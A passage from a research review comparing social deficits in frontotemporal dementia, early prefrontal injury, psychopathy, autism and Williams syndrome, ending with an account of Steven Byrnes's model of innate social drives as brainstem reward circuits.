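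Another study makes a lack of horror more likely. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* included low-conflict dilemmas, in which nearly all healthy people reject the harmful option. Patients accepted it more often, and those who accepted it most were also worst at processing emotion in faces, even after the researchers adjusted for general mental decline and problems with grammar. Patients' answers were also related to the volume of the lower middle part of the frontal lobes and to activity in the anterior insula.

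Early in the disease, many patients keep most of their social knowledge but lose the feeling that goes with it. They retain simple rules best, but already have trouble with judgments that require combining several facts about other people.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation for why a man with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia might pocket a chocolate bar and walk out of the shop. He may know that this is theft but feel no unease, feel uneasy but be unable to stop himself, no longer understand how customers are expected to behave, or be too apathetic to queue.

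Liljegren and colleagues favour the second explanation, lost inhibition. They think damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior insula and anterior cingulate removes the circuits that hold back inappropriate behaviour. This fits sudden acts, such as grabbing food, and patients who admit they did wrong. But people who act on impulse usually regret it afterwards, and one of Liljegren's patients, who kept asking strangers for their telephone numbers, told the police he felt no remorse. Poor inhibition also does not easily explain why a woman went back to the same property every day, since she had plenty of time to change her mind.

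A missing emotional response explains both of these cases better. A person who feels no discomfort at the thought of an angry owner has little reason to hold back and nothing to regret. The weak embarrassment, the weak response to errors and the footbridge answers all support this explanation. However, it doesn't explain why the person wants to trespass. Some of the behaviour seems to come from new cravings and fixations, which are a separate feature of the disease.

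Lost knowledge is the most plausible explanation for misconduct when the temporal lobes are worst affected. People with the semantic variant, who lose the meaning of things, also steal, but Liljegren and colleagues link much of this to a compulsive attraction to small or shiny objects. One woman opened unlocked cars to take the loose change. It would be hard to show that she did this because she had forgotten what theft is, and not because she found coins irresistible.

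Apathy is the most common feature in the Sydney patients, and it can look like coldness. A husband who never asks how his wife's operation went may not care about her, or he may no longer start conversations about anything. Relatives' ratings of empathy can't easily distinguish the two. But apathy explains only what patients fail to do, and it should lead them to commit fewer offences, not more.

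Ideally, researchers would look for double dissociations between these problems, but the disease makes this difficult. Only eight of the 110 patients in Sydney had both disinhibition and loss of empathy without apathy. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* also links apathy and disinhibition to damage in overlapping areas, although apathy is linked more to the upper and middle frontal lobes and disinhibition to the insula. Most patients probably have several of these problems at once. The missing emotional response best explains their most striking trait, which is that they know the rule, break it and do not mind. Their considerate habits may then weaken further, if learned desires fade without rewarding feelings to support them.

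### When the injury comes in infancy

Researchers have compared people who injured the ventromedial prefrontal cortex at different ages to find out whether people also need feelings to learn how to behave in the first place. This region is the lower middle surface of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex.

Adults who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex usually keep their intelligence, memory and language but become self-centred, unempathetic and bad at making decisions, according to earlier research summarised in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*. Like patients with frontotemporal dementia, they can generally still state moral rules. They are also more willing than other people to harm one person to save several. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that they lack the sweating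 response that healthy people have before endorsing such harm.

In 1999, researchers at the University of Iowa described two adults who had suffered brain damage in infancy. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three punishment had little effect on her. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and later she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The other, a man of 23, had an operation for a brain tumour at three months. He had only mild problems at primary school, but as an adult he ran up debts, stole clumsily and threatened people. Neither showed any guilt. Both had stable, well-educated parents and siblings who behaved normally.

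The two did well on tests of intelligence. But when given moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, and they could think of few ways to resolve a conflict with someone else. Patients injured as adults usually do well on such questions.

Both groups failed a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose more in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid these decks and begin to sweat slightly before choosing from them. The two young adults, like patients injured later in life, kept choosing the bad decks and never developed the sweating response. Age at injury therefore made little difference to the missing emotional signal but a large difference to moral knowledge. The simplest explanation is that people need the signal to learn moral rules but not to remember them, which also fits Blair's account of psychopathy.

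However, two people are very little evidence, and the woman's injury affected both sides of her brain while the man's affected only the right. Both did badly on a planning puzzle, so they may have failed to learn rules because they were bad at learning from any kind of feedback. Children who recover well from such injuries have less reason to see a neurologist, so the published cases may be the worst.

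*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) tested a larger group of people with a rare condition, an injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex while growing up. The researchers asked whether it was acceptable to break a moral rule or hurt someone for one's own benefit. Examples included lying on a résumé and harming an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. Patients injured early accepted such selfish acts more often than the comparison participants did, as did people with psychopathy. Patients injured as adults rejected these acts, as most people do.

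This supports the earlier finding with a simpler test, in which participants only had to judge each act, not reason aloud about it. But the resemblance to psychopathy is limited. People with psychopathy do not usually have such damage, and the wrongdoing of the two patients from 1999 was impulsive and obvious, not calculated.

Frontotemporal dementia resembles adult brain injuries more closely than childhood ones, as its late onset would predict. But patients with the dementia often steal, while the Iowa team reported that its more than 25 patients with adult injuries generally did not. The dementia also damages the insula and the temporal lobes, so the number of regions affected may matter as well as the age when damage begins.

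### Is there a network for criminal behaviour?

Strokes, tumours and head injuries occasionally seem to turn law-abiding people into criminals. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, found 17 published cases in which criminal behaviour clearly began after brain damage. The damage was in the frontal lobes in some patients and the temporal lobes in others, and no single region was damaged in all of them.

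The team therefore used lesion network mapping, which is based on the idea that damage can disturb distant regions connected to the injured spot. They marked each patient's injury on a standard map of the brain, then used scans of healthy people to find other regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at that location. They then looked for regions connected to the injuries of all 17 patients.

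All 17 injuries were connected to the same network, and injuries that cause four other neurological or psychiatric conditions had a different pattern of connections. A second set of 23 cases, in which the timing was less certain, gave the same result. The network included regions involved in moral judgment, weighing the value of choices and understanding other minds, but not those involved in cognitive control or empathy.

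This result counts against lost inhibition or a simple loss of empathy as the main cause of criminal behaviour after brain injury. It fits better with the idea that patients no longer give the usual weight to the consequences of their actions. But the cases involved many kinds of crime, and a connection to a region does not prove that the region has stopped working. The result also may not apply to frontotemporal dementia, which directly damages regions linked to empathy.

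The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors tend to publish a single case only when a brain injury seems to have changed someone's behaviour. Many people with similar injuries but no criminal behaviour never appear in the literature. According to the Harvard Gazette (2017), Michael Fox, a senior member of the team, said the researchers did not yet know how well the method could predict behaviour.

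*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, a 2026 study, identified a cluster of 47 patients whose injuries were connected to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The network for this cluster closely resembled Darby's, and the cluster included 25 of the study's 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour. The other 22 patients in the cluster had no reported criminal behaviour, although they too had become aggressive and their injuries were connected to much the same regions. Darby's team had suggested that genes, surroundings and social circumstances also affect whether a person with such an injury commits a crime.

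## Which social capacities separate when the conditions are compared directly?

Researchers usually study frontotemporal dementia, psychopathy, autism and Williams syndrome separately, with different tests and comparison groups. If autistic children do badly on one team's empathy test and callous children do badly on another's, they might have the same problem or unrelated ones. A few teams have given two groups the same tests, and the clearest result is that autistic boys have more trouble working out what other people think, while callous boys care less about how other people feel.

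### Knowing and caring

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Of these, 21 had serious conduct problems and high callous-unemotional scores, 23 had conduct problems but low callous-unemotional scores, 21 had autism, and 31 had none of these.

Two tasks measured how well the boys understood other minds. In one, a boy hides chocolate he was supposed to share with a girl, not knowing that she is watching through the window. Participants had to say where he thinks she will look for it. In the other, they described cartoons in which two triangles move as if one were tricking the other.

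Two more tasks measured feeling. In one, the boys imagined hurting another boy and rated how much they would care about the consequences. In the other, they rated how strongly they would feel fear, guilt and other emotions in various situations. These stories stated what the other person felt, so the boys did not have to infer it.

The callous boys said they would care less about a victim's feelings than the comparison boys did, at least when they had attacked him to get something they wanted. They also said they would feel less bad about their own behaviour than the autistic boys said they would. They reported less fear too, averaging 2.3 out of 4 against the autistic boys' 3.1. But every callous boy scored the full 14 points on the chocolate story, while the autistic boys averaged 13.2. Boys with conduct problems but few callous traits did not differ reliably from the comparison boys on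 any task.

Each group therefore did better than the other on one kind of test, the pattern required for a double dissociation. Differences in intelligence are unlikely to explain this, because the callous boys had the lowest average IQ (87, compared with 94 for the autistic boys) and still did better on the chocolate story.

The chocolate story was too easy, and nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so half of the crossover depends on a difference of less than one point. On the harder triangles task, the callous boys averaged 12.3, between the comparison boys' 13.8 and the autistic boys' 11.2, and did not differ reliably from either group. The other half of the crossover depends on what boys said about themselves, and a boy who wants to seem tough may say that he wouldn't care.

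### Replications and failures

The best replication is a 2012 study in which Schwenck's group tested 192 German boys using film clips, which are closer to real life than written stories. Boys with conduct disorder and high callous traits were less moved by the clips than every other group, but they recognised emotions and understood other people's perspectives normally. The autistic boys had trouble understanding perspectives and were slower to recognise sadness, but the clips affected them emotionally. The study is one of 36 reviewed in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024).

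A brain-scanning study of 79 teenage boys, also in the review, separates the two conditions less clearly. When the boys identified emotions, the autistic group responded less than the others in regions involved in thinking about minds. When they attended to their own emotional reaction, only the group with callous traits responded less in part of the insula and a nearby frontal region, but the amygdala responded less than usual in both groups.

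Vilas, Reniers and Ludlow (2021), in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, found no such split. Their participants watched people describe real events, such as a break-up or a birthday, and pressed keys to show how good or bad they thought the speaker felt from moment to moment. Each participant's score was the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's own. Scores averaged 0.57 for typical adolescents, 0.53 for autistic ones and 0.47 for those with behavioural difficulties, and these differences were not statistically significant. The three groups also did not differ reliably on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings.

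This failure to replicate is fairly weak evidence. Only 17 participants had behavioural difficulties, the schools did not disclose their diagnoses, and many probably had milder problems than the boys in the earlier studies. But the participants with behavioural difficulties rated their own understanding of others slightly lower than the autistic participants rated theirs, the reverse of what Jones and colleagues' results would predict.

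Parents' reports raise a similar problem. Georgiou, Shalev and colleagues (2026), in *Empathic Disequilibrium in Autistic Traits and CU Traits*, asked the parents of 163 Cypriot children aged 4 to 10 about the children's empathy. Autistic traits correlated negatively with understanding others' feelings (−0.49) but hardly at all with sharing them (−0.09), as expected. Callous traits also correlated more strongly with understanding (−0.46) than with sharing (−0.23).

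Age might explain this. In 2009, Dadds's group found that boys under nine with more callous traits had more difficulty identifying other people's feelings. Perhaps callous children learn to read people later than others do, without the help of a strong emotional reaction. But the studies of younger children mostly relied on questionnaires filled in by parents, while those that found normal understanding tested older children directly. The method could explain the difference just as well. A parent who sees a child ignore his crying sister cannot easily tell whether he hasn't noticed or doesn't care.

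### Are autism and Williams syndrome opposites?

Asada and Itakura (2012) concluded in *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* that people with the two conditions differ sharply in their interest in faces and their motivation to be with others. This contrast is why the conditions are called mirror images.

*Symptoms of autism in Williams syndrome* compared 24 people with Williams syndrome, 24 with autism and 24 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Parents reported more problems with social motivation in the autistic group, which averaged 16.0 on a scale where higher scores mean more problems, than in the Williams group (10.2) or the ADHD group (8.7). But when interviewers asked parents about social difficulties in early childhood, the typical score was 8 for Williams syndrome, close to the 9 for autism and well above the 2 for ADHD. Parents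 also said that 92 per cent of the Williams group had trouble recognising when someone was taking advantage of them, compared with 67 per cent of the autistic group.

The two groups therefore differ in how readily they approach people, but both have trouble understanding them. The Williams group's score was close to the population average, but the questionnaire counts problems and cannot record too much enthusiasm, so the comparison cannot show that people with Williams syndrome are more motivated than average. The Williams group was also about ten years older than the autistic group and had an average IQ of 57, compared with 92, which could account for much of its trouble understanding people.

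Some people have both Williams syndrome and autism, so the two conditions cannot be opposite ends of one scale. Three of the 24 people with Williams syndrome met the criteria for autism. *Autistic Disorder in Patients with Williams-Beuren Syndrome* describes nine French people with the usual Williams deletion who also met the criteria and did not speak. Doctors had diagnosed their autism before finding the deletion, so these cases do not show how common the combination is, though they show that the deletion does not guarantee sociability.

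### Comparing all the conditions

The table combines the direct comparisons with the evidence on each condition. "Altered" means weaker or stronger than usual on average, and "untested" means the experiments do not isolate that capacity. Where laboratory tests of behaviour give different results from questionnaires or brain scans, the table shows the behavioural result.

| Capacity | Complete amygdala damage | Williams syndrome | Autism | Psychopathy and callous traits | Frontotemporal dementia |
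|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orienting to faces | Altered (less) | Altered (more) | Altered (less) | Mixed | Untested |
| Social fear | Altered (less) | Altered (less) | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| Social reward | Untested | Altered (more) | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |
| Response to distress | Mixed | Mixed | Spared | Altered (less) | Altered (less) |
| Understanding of minds | Mixed | Mixed | Altered (less) | Spared | Altered (less) |
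| Rule-following | Spared | Mixed | Spared | Altered (less) | Altered (less) |

The dementia column relies partly on comparisons with Alzheimer's disease, which help to rule out general mental decline as the explanation. *Exploring the Relationship Between Deficits in Social Cognition and Neurodegenerative Dementia* found that 8 of 10 such studies reported a specific problem with understanding minds in behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, and 11 of 14 reported a larger deficit in emotional processing or empathy than in Alzheimer's. Because this variant impairs both capacities, it cannot help show whether they are separate.

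One double dissociation in the table is well supported. Autistic people have trouble understanding other people's minds but respond to their distress, and callous people show the reverse. Autistic people also mostly respect moral rules despite misreading people, while psychopathic people break them despite reading people well. If Blair is right that moral rules get their force from a reaction to other people's distress, this is largely the same dissociation measured another way.

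Fear of strangers and concern for others seem likely to separate too. S.M. has little wariness of people but does not prey on them, while callous people hurt others without being moved. A double dissociation would also require evidence that callous people are as wary of strangers as other people are. Experiments on psychopathy have mostly used electric shocks and threatening pictures, which test fear in general rather than wariness of strangers.

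### Could a general difference explain the pattern?

Some of these differences could be differences in severity alone. The psychopathic offenders in *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* had weak brain responses to nearly every expression except crying. Maguire and colleagues report that the autistic men had weak responses only to laughter and disgust, so they might have a milder form of the same problem.

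A difference in severity can't explain why autistic boys score lower on one task and callous boys on the other, but two differences that aren't specifically social could. Working out what one person thinks another knows means keeping several facts in mind at once, so a weak working memory would lower an autistic boy's score. How bad a boy says he would feel depends on how strongly he reacts to anything unpleasant, so low arousal would lower a callous boy's score.

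Jones and colleagues found some evidence against generally low arousal. The callous boys reported about as much happiness, disgust and embarrassment as the others, and the only reliable difference was that they reported less fear. It is still unclear whether they lack a social reaction or are simply less fearful. Low arousal also doesn't explain Williams syndrome, in which people respond weakly to eye contact and threatening faces but are warm towards others and often anxious about other things.

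Some people also have trouble identifying their own emotions, a trait called alexithymia, and might give low ratings to feelings that they do have. In a study of 110 adults in Maguire and colleagues' review, psychopathic traits were linked to weaker sharing of feelings and autistic traits to poorer perspective-taking, but alexithymia was separately linked to how much people shared feelings. A test that asks people to rate their emotions may therefore measure both how much they feel and how well they can identify what they feel.

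"Response to distress" also covers two reactions. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, a 2026 study, distinguishes personal distress (becoming upset oneself) from empathic concern (compassion for the other person). It suggests that studies of autism may disagree partly because some measure one and some the other. In one British study, students with many autistic traits reported more personal distress than those with few, but similar concern. If the same is true of autistic people, "spared" is accurate for their concern but leaves out their greater personal distress.

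### The same behaviour with different causes

Maguire and colleagues describe a Dutch eye-tracking study of 122 male adolescents. Both the autistic participants and those with disruptive behaviour disorders looked at the eyes of emotional faces less than typical adolescents did, except when the faces were sad. From the eye-tracking results alone, one might conclude that both groups lacked the same instinct.

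In a study of 171 young people aged 10 to 16, those with high callous traits became better at recognising fear when the researchers directed their gaze to the eyes, as Dadds had found. But more autistic traits were associated with worse emotion recognition only when gaze was directed. That link disappeared after the researchers allowed for conduct problems, so the evidence for a difference between the two traits is suggestive at best.

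S.M. and autistic people may also look less at the eyes for different reasons. S.M. lacks the amygdala signal that draws the gaze there, whereas in autism the amygdala may respond too strongly. *Eye Gaze in Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes two experiments by Dalton and colleagues in which autistic participants who looked at the eyes longer had more amygdala activity, while other participants did not show this link. This fits the idea that eye contact is uncomfortable for some autistic people, but the correlation does not show whether looking raised the activity, the activity affected looking, or something else affected both.

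People can catch fewer yawns for different reasons. *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits* tested 97 students. According to Maguire and colleagues' summary, students with many psychopathic traits and students with many autistic traits both caught fewer yawns than other people. Among those with autistic traits, this depended partly on how little they looked at the eyes. Among those with psychopathic traits, it was unrelated to gaze, and they also caught less itching. The students with autistic traits may therefore have missed the signal, while those with psychopathic traits may have seen it and reacted less.

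### When one person has two conditions

Many people have traits from more than one column of the table. *Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* reports that 47 of 92 autistic adolescents (51 per cent) scored above a cutoff for callous traits meant to identify the top 6 per cent of the population. Carter Leno, Bedford and colleagues (2021), in *Callous-unemotional traits in youth with autism spectrum disorder (ASD)*, later put the figure at 22 per cent of 211 young people. Among the children Georgiou and colleagues studied, autistic and callous traits correlated at 0.60, but the correlation was probably higher because the researchers had deliberately included many children with low empathy.

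Some of this overlap comes from the questionnaires. Maguire and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the standard questionnaires for callous traits work in autistic children, who may score higher just because they show their feelings less. Only eight of the 47 high-scoring adolescents had conduct problems, which would be surprising if most of them were callous in the usual sense.

The overlap between autism and psychopathic traits is probably not just an error of measurement. In 2006, Rogers and colleagues studied 28 autistic boys at a school for pupils with violent or difficult behaviour. Those with high psychopathic traits were worse than the others at recognising sadness and at telling moral rules from conventional ones, but their autism was no more severe and their understanding of other people's minds was no worse. Rogers's group called this a "double hit", meaning that a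 few children have two separate problems. Likewise, in the study of 92 adolescents, callous traits went with poor recognition of fear but not with poor understanding of minds. In Carter Leno's larger sample, though, callous traits went with slower but not less accurate recognition of fear.

Twin evidence also suggests separate causes. Maguire and colleagues summarise a study of 642 twin pairs in which most of the genetic influences on psychopathic tendencies did not affect autistic traits.

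Overlap between the conditions is unlikely to have created the difference between autistic and callous boys. Jones and colleagues could not rule out undiagnosed autism among the boys they recruited from schools for behavioural difficulties, but they note that including such boys would probably have made the groups look more alike.

The evidence is strongest for treating response to distress and understanding of minds as separate capacities, because several teams have found that one can be impaired without the other, even within autism. It is still uncertain whether the weak response to distress in psychopathy is specifically social or part of a wider lack of fear. Evidence from Williams syndrome and infant monkeys also supports separating social fear from other fears. The evidence for social reward as a separate capacity is weaker, because a person who approaches others eagerly may enjoy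 them more or fear them less. Orienting to faces is a useful measure of behaviour, but it cannot identify a particular missing drive because too many different problems can alter it. Rule-following does not seem to be a single capacity, since many people with frontotemporal dementia can still state the rules they break.

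## What set of innate drives could produce these patterns?

A person's response to distress, understanding of minds and fear of strangers can change at least partly independently of one another. A theory of the innate drives behind them should specify what the genome builds and which part of that differs in each condition. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who taught himself neuroscience, published a detailed proposal in 2024 and has extended it since. He comments on autism and psychopathy but does not apply the proposal to S.M., Williams syndrome or frontotemporal dementia, so any conclusions about those three are inferences from his model.

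### Why social feelings are hard to explain

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The other consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. The genome wires this second part for particular jobs. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain.

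Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem compute the brain's reward function, which gives each moment a positive score if it is good and a negative one if it is bad. Reward here means a signal inside the brain, so a hungry mouse gets reward when it eats cheese, but the cheese itself is not a reward. *Social drives 1* (2025), one of Byrnes's follow-up essays, distinguishes innate drives from desires. A drive, such as hunger, is a circuit that produces reward signals. A desire, such as longing for the soup at a particular café, is a learned idea that seems good because the person was thinking of it just before a reward.

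A fixed circuit can easily respond to low blood sugar, but it is much harder to see how one could respond to an insult. Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies her friend is stupid, and he feels hurt. His knowledge of Rita, politics and sarcasm consists of learned patterns of activity in his cortex. The genome cannot connect those patterns to the hypothalamus in advance, because it has no information about Rita or which neurons will represent her. Learning cannot make the connection by itself either, because it needs some signal that shows when its answer is right. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, because the symbols in the cortex have no labels that a fixed circuit could use.

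There would be no puzzle if the genome built concepts of people and feelings directly into the cortex. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes accepts that this is possible, but he thinks the puzzle can be solved without it.

### From noticing a person to reading a feeling

Byrnes's solution starts with crude brainstem detectors for faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. CONSPEC, the proposed face detector in newborns, would be one of them. Any of these detectors can switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific", which indicates only that another person is present.

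Learned predictors then extend the reaction to situations that the detectors miss. In Byrnes's example, a brainstem detector makes a person jittery when they see a skittering shape, and a predictor, perhaps in the amygdala, learns which thoughts tend to come with that reaction. Later, hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa is enough to make the person jittery. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can switch on the conspecific signal.

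The detector also forces the person to attend to the spider. Otherwise, someone who was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared might learn to be jittery about the singer.

The circuit then needs a signal of what the other person feels. Byrnes proposes that one predictor learns from the observer's own body, for example that a conscious feeling of stress goes with a racing heart. When the conspecific signal comes on, the observer's attention to their own body lapses for a fraction of a second. The cortex can still represent feelings, but they now fit whatever the observer is looking at. If the observer is looking at Zoe and she looks tense, the idea of stress becomes active and the predictor responds as it would to the observer's own stress. Because the conspecific signal is on at the same time, the hypothalamus can treat the stress as Zoe's.

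The predictor must stop learning at this moment. Otherwise, it would learn that Zoe's stress does not make one's own heart race, and would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings. A separate predictor learns how meetings with Zoe usually turn out for oneself. If Zoe is a bullying boss, that predictor will signal stress even when she is cheerful.

On this account, social instincts can react to what someone feels but not directly to what they see or believe, because the hypothalamus has its own signals for pain, pleasure and arousal but none for objects such as saxophones. Byrnes does not apply this to callous boys, but it would help explain how they can understand other people's minds without caring about their feelings. Working out what someone believes would take only ordinary learning in the cortex, while caring would also need the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

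### The formula

Two more settings determine what the other person's feeling does to the observer. One is how far the observer regards that person as a friend or an enemy, which decides whether the person's pleasure feels good or bad. The other is arousal, the bodily alertness that jumps when someone important appears. Byrnes gives the example of a neighbour and a boss who are both friendly. The boss's moods affect us more because more depends on them. Leaving out many details, the model becomes:

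reward = own outcome + detected × sign × weight × other's perceived feeling

"Own outcome" covers everything that has nothing to do with the other person's feelings, such as food or an injury. "Detected" is 1 if the conspecific signal is on and 0 if it is off. The sign is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and arousal sets the weight. Here are some invented values for people who witness an accident that does not affect them, so that their own outcome is 0:

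| Who is hurt | Detected | Sign | Weight | Perceived feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 1 | +1 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
| An enemy | 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | +6 |
| Someone who seems unimportant | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| A friend whom the witness has not noticed | 0 | +1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

Byrnes suspects that arousal is more than a multiplier, because very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed. The formula omits this effect, which matters for autism.

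### Four kinds of social reward

Compassion and the wish to be admired seem like separate motives, but Byrnes thinks the same circuit produces both. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone, she is almost always thinking about that person. Eye contact also strongly activates the detectors, so people are especially sensitive to Zoe's feelings at just the moments when those feelings are about them. They therefore learn to want Zoe to feel good about them in particular, as well as to feel good in general. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

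| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: wanting the friend to be happy | Approval: wanting the friend to like and admire one |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: enjoying the enemy's suffering | Provocation: wanting to pick a fight |

If compassion and the wish for approval come from one circuit, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other. Byrnes thinks they don't, and explains this by differences in when the circuit becomes active. Someone who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will mostly get social rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will care more about being liked than about how others are doing.

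How much we want someone's approval also doesn't depend much on whether their opinion is useful. Byrnes's nine-year-old son constantly tries to impress his parents but barely cared that a four-year-old idolised him. On this model, the difference is that his parents cause more physiological arousal in him.

### Why ordinary people fail to sympathise

A person with a normal circuit can still feel nothing for someone who is suffering, and *Social drives 1* describes five ways this can happen. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may be thinking about them without seeing them as a person, perhaps because a deformity holds the observer's attention. In both cases the conspecific signal stays off. If the sufferer seems to be an enemy, the sign becomes negative, and if they seem unimportant, the weight is small. The observer may also wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine.

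People also have a reason to make these failures happen, because sympathy for someone in pain is unpleasant. Helping can end that feeling, but it is often easier to look away, or to decide that the person deserves the pain or is exaggerating it. So a stronger sympathy drive may make someone more likely to help, but also more likely to avoid places like hospitals, where they would see people in pain.

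Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to suffering. He suggests that they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety keeps drawing their attention back to the problem, and that love and a general interest in other people also contribute. If so, concern for others depends on several drives that reinforce one another. Someone who lacked only the wish for approval might look away from suffering more often, even with normal sympathy.

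### What keeps a desire alive

A learned desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. If someone tries a hobby that is miserable and embarrassing every time, they might go back once but probably not ten times. Byrnes thinks this continues throughout adult life, so even a desire someone has had for decades can disappear if the reward behind it does.

Suppose helping a friend has a learned value of 10, and each experience closes a tenth of the gap between this value and the reward the person actually gets. If helping stops being rewarding, the value falls to 9 after one experience, to about half its original level after seven, and to about a tenth after 22. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how fast such values fall in people.

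Some kinds of learning do stop. Byrnes suggests that when baby geese imprint, the predictor that recognises the mother stops learning after a few hours. So the brain can make a preference permanent, but he does not think it does this with ordinary desires.

If someone sees a friend crying and closes their eyes, the detectors have nothing to respond to. Without anything else to keep the reward negative, the person would soon learn that closing their eyes ends it. Byrnes proposes that the learned predictors feed into the reward circuit, so the thought of the crying friend still produces real negative reward. Concern for people who are out of sight therefore stays stable as long as the predictors keep working.

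### Applying the model to the conditions

The table shows which part of the model might differ in each condition.

| Condition | Possible difference | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Low arousal, so a small weight | Byrnes |
| Autism | Excessive arousal, especially during direct contact | Byrnes |
| Complete amygdala damage | Loss of learned predictors, but not of drives | Inference from his model |
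| Williams syndrome | Less fear of strangers and a stronger general interest in people | Inference from his model |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Other people's feelings no longer reach the drive | Inference from his model |

Byrnes says that the drive to be liked seems to be essentially absent in some people with psychopathy. He suspects the cause is low arousal, which would weaken every kind of social reward while leaving hunger and the pleasure of money alone. This resembles Blair's account of a weak reaction to distress, but it also covers a loss of interest in approval. It fits the weak sweating response to distressed people, but not the finding that people with highly manipulative traits worked relatively harder for social approval than for money. It also doesn't easily explain why the brains of the offenders in Groningen responded nearly normally when they were told to empathise. An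 instruction might direct their attention to the other person, but there is no obvious reason why it would correct low arousal.

Low arousal, like the loss of Blair's mechanism, could explain callousness but not cruelty. Byrnes separately proposes a drive to be feared, which would make dominance rewarding, but low arousal would weaken that drive too. He has suggested elsewhere that some people with low arousal are cruel partly because they are bored and want stimulation.

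Byrnes thinks the problem in autism is too much arousal. His view draws on *The intense world theory*, which attributes autism to overactive local circuits, mainly in the cortex and amygdala. According to The Transmitter, by 2014 the theory had attracted much interest from the popular press but very little academic scrutiny. In Byrnes's version, many autistic people avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming, but they still react readily to people at the edge of their vision or voices in the distance. Their circuit would therefore be active mostly when nobody is thinking about them, which would leave them with fairly typical compassion but an unusually weak wish to be liked.

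The prediction about compassion fits the evidence that autistic people respond to others' distress. The prediction about approval fits less well, since most autistic adolescents and adults say they want friends about as much as other people do. If direct attention is the problem, the gap in looking between autistic and non-autistic people should be largest when someone addresses the viewer, but Hedger and colleagues found that it was smallest. Most of those studies used people on a screen, who may be much less overwhelming than people in the room.

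### Strangers and the amygdala

Byrnes sketches how fear of strangers might work, though he does not feel strongly that it happens this way in humans. When a toddler sees an unfamiliar adult, the detectors signal that an adult is near. The predictors have not yet learned anything about this person, so the brainstem defaults to fear, and the predictors learn that the stranger is frightening. If the stranger stays, plays and does no harm, other predictors respond to the fun, the fear subsides, and the child learns to expect safety, so the stranger's next visit causes no alarm.

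The sketch needs an age at which the default fear of strangers begins, because newborns are not wary of them. But the sketch fits the finding that infants adopted from institutions often become indiscriminately friendly. An infant who has met dozens of carers might learn to expect safety from adults in general, although Byrnes does not discuss this case. People with Williams syndrome might have a weak default fear, or might learn too easily that strangers are safe.

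However, the formula does not explain their eagerness for company. If a larger weight made smiles more rewarding, it would also make frowns more painful, so we would expect them to be socially anxious, which they rarely are. A better candidate is a general drive to think about and interact with other people, which Byrnes treats as separate from the circuit. If the deletion strengthened this drive, that could explain why infants with the syndrome look longer at both their mothers and strangers.

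S.M. is harder to explain. Byrnes puts many of the learned predictors in the amygdala, especially those that connect what we see with bodily arousal. Losing it would break that connection but leave the fear reaction intact. Feinstein's team gave a similar explanation for her panic after inhaling carbon dioxide. Lower arousal around people would also reduce the weight, which might explain why she never reported guilt or shame in her diary.

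But in the sketch of fear of strangers, fear is the default and the predictors suppress it, so a child who lost the predictors should become more afraid of strangers. Macaques that lost the amygdala soon after birth became more afraid of other monkeys. S.M., however, who probably lost hers at about ten, stands closer to strangers than anyone in the comparison group. By that age she may have learned to expect safety from people in general and stored this outside the amygdala. Alternatively, the sketch may be wrong, and adult wariness may depend on the amygdala to produce the fear. The model itself gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

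### Frontotemporal dementia as a broken connection

The disease tests Byrnes's claim that a desire needs continuing reward. He guesses that the predictor that picks up other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, and the anterior cingulate is among the first regions the disease damages. If he is right, the patients' drives could be intact but no longer receive information about how others feel. The perceived feeling in the formula would be close to 0 whoever was suffering.

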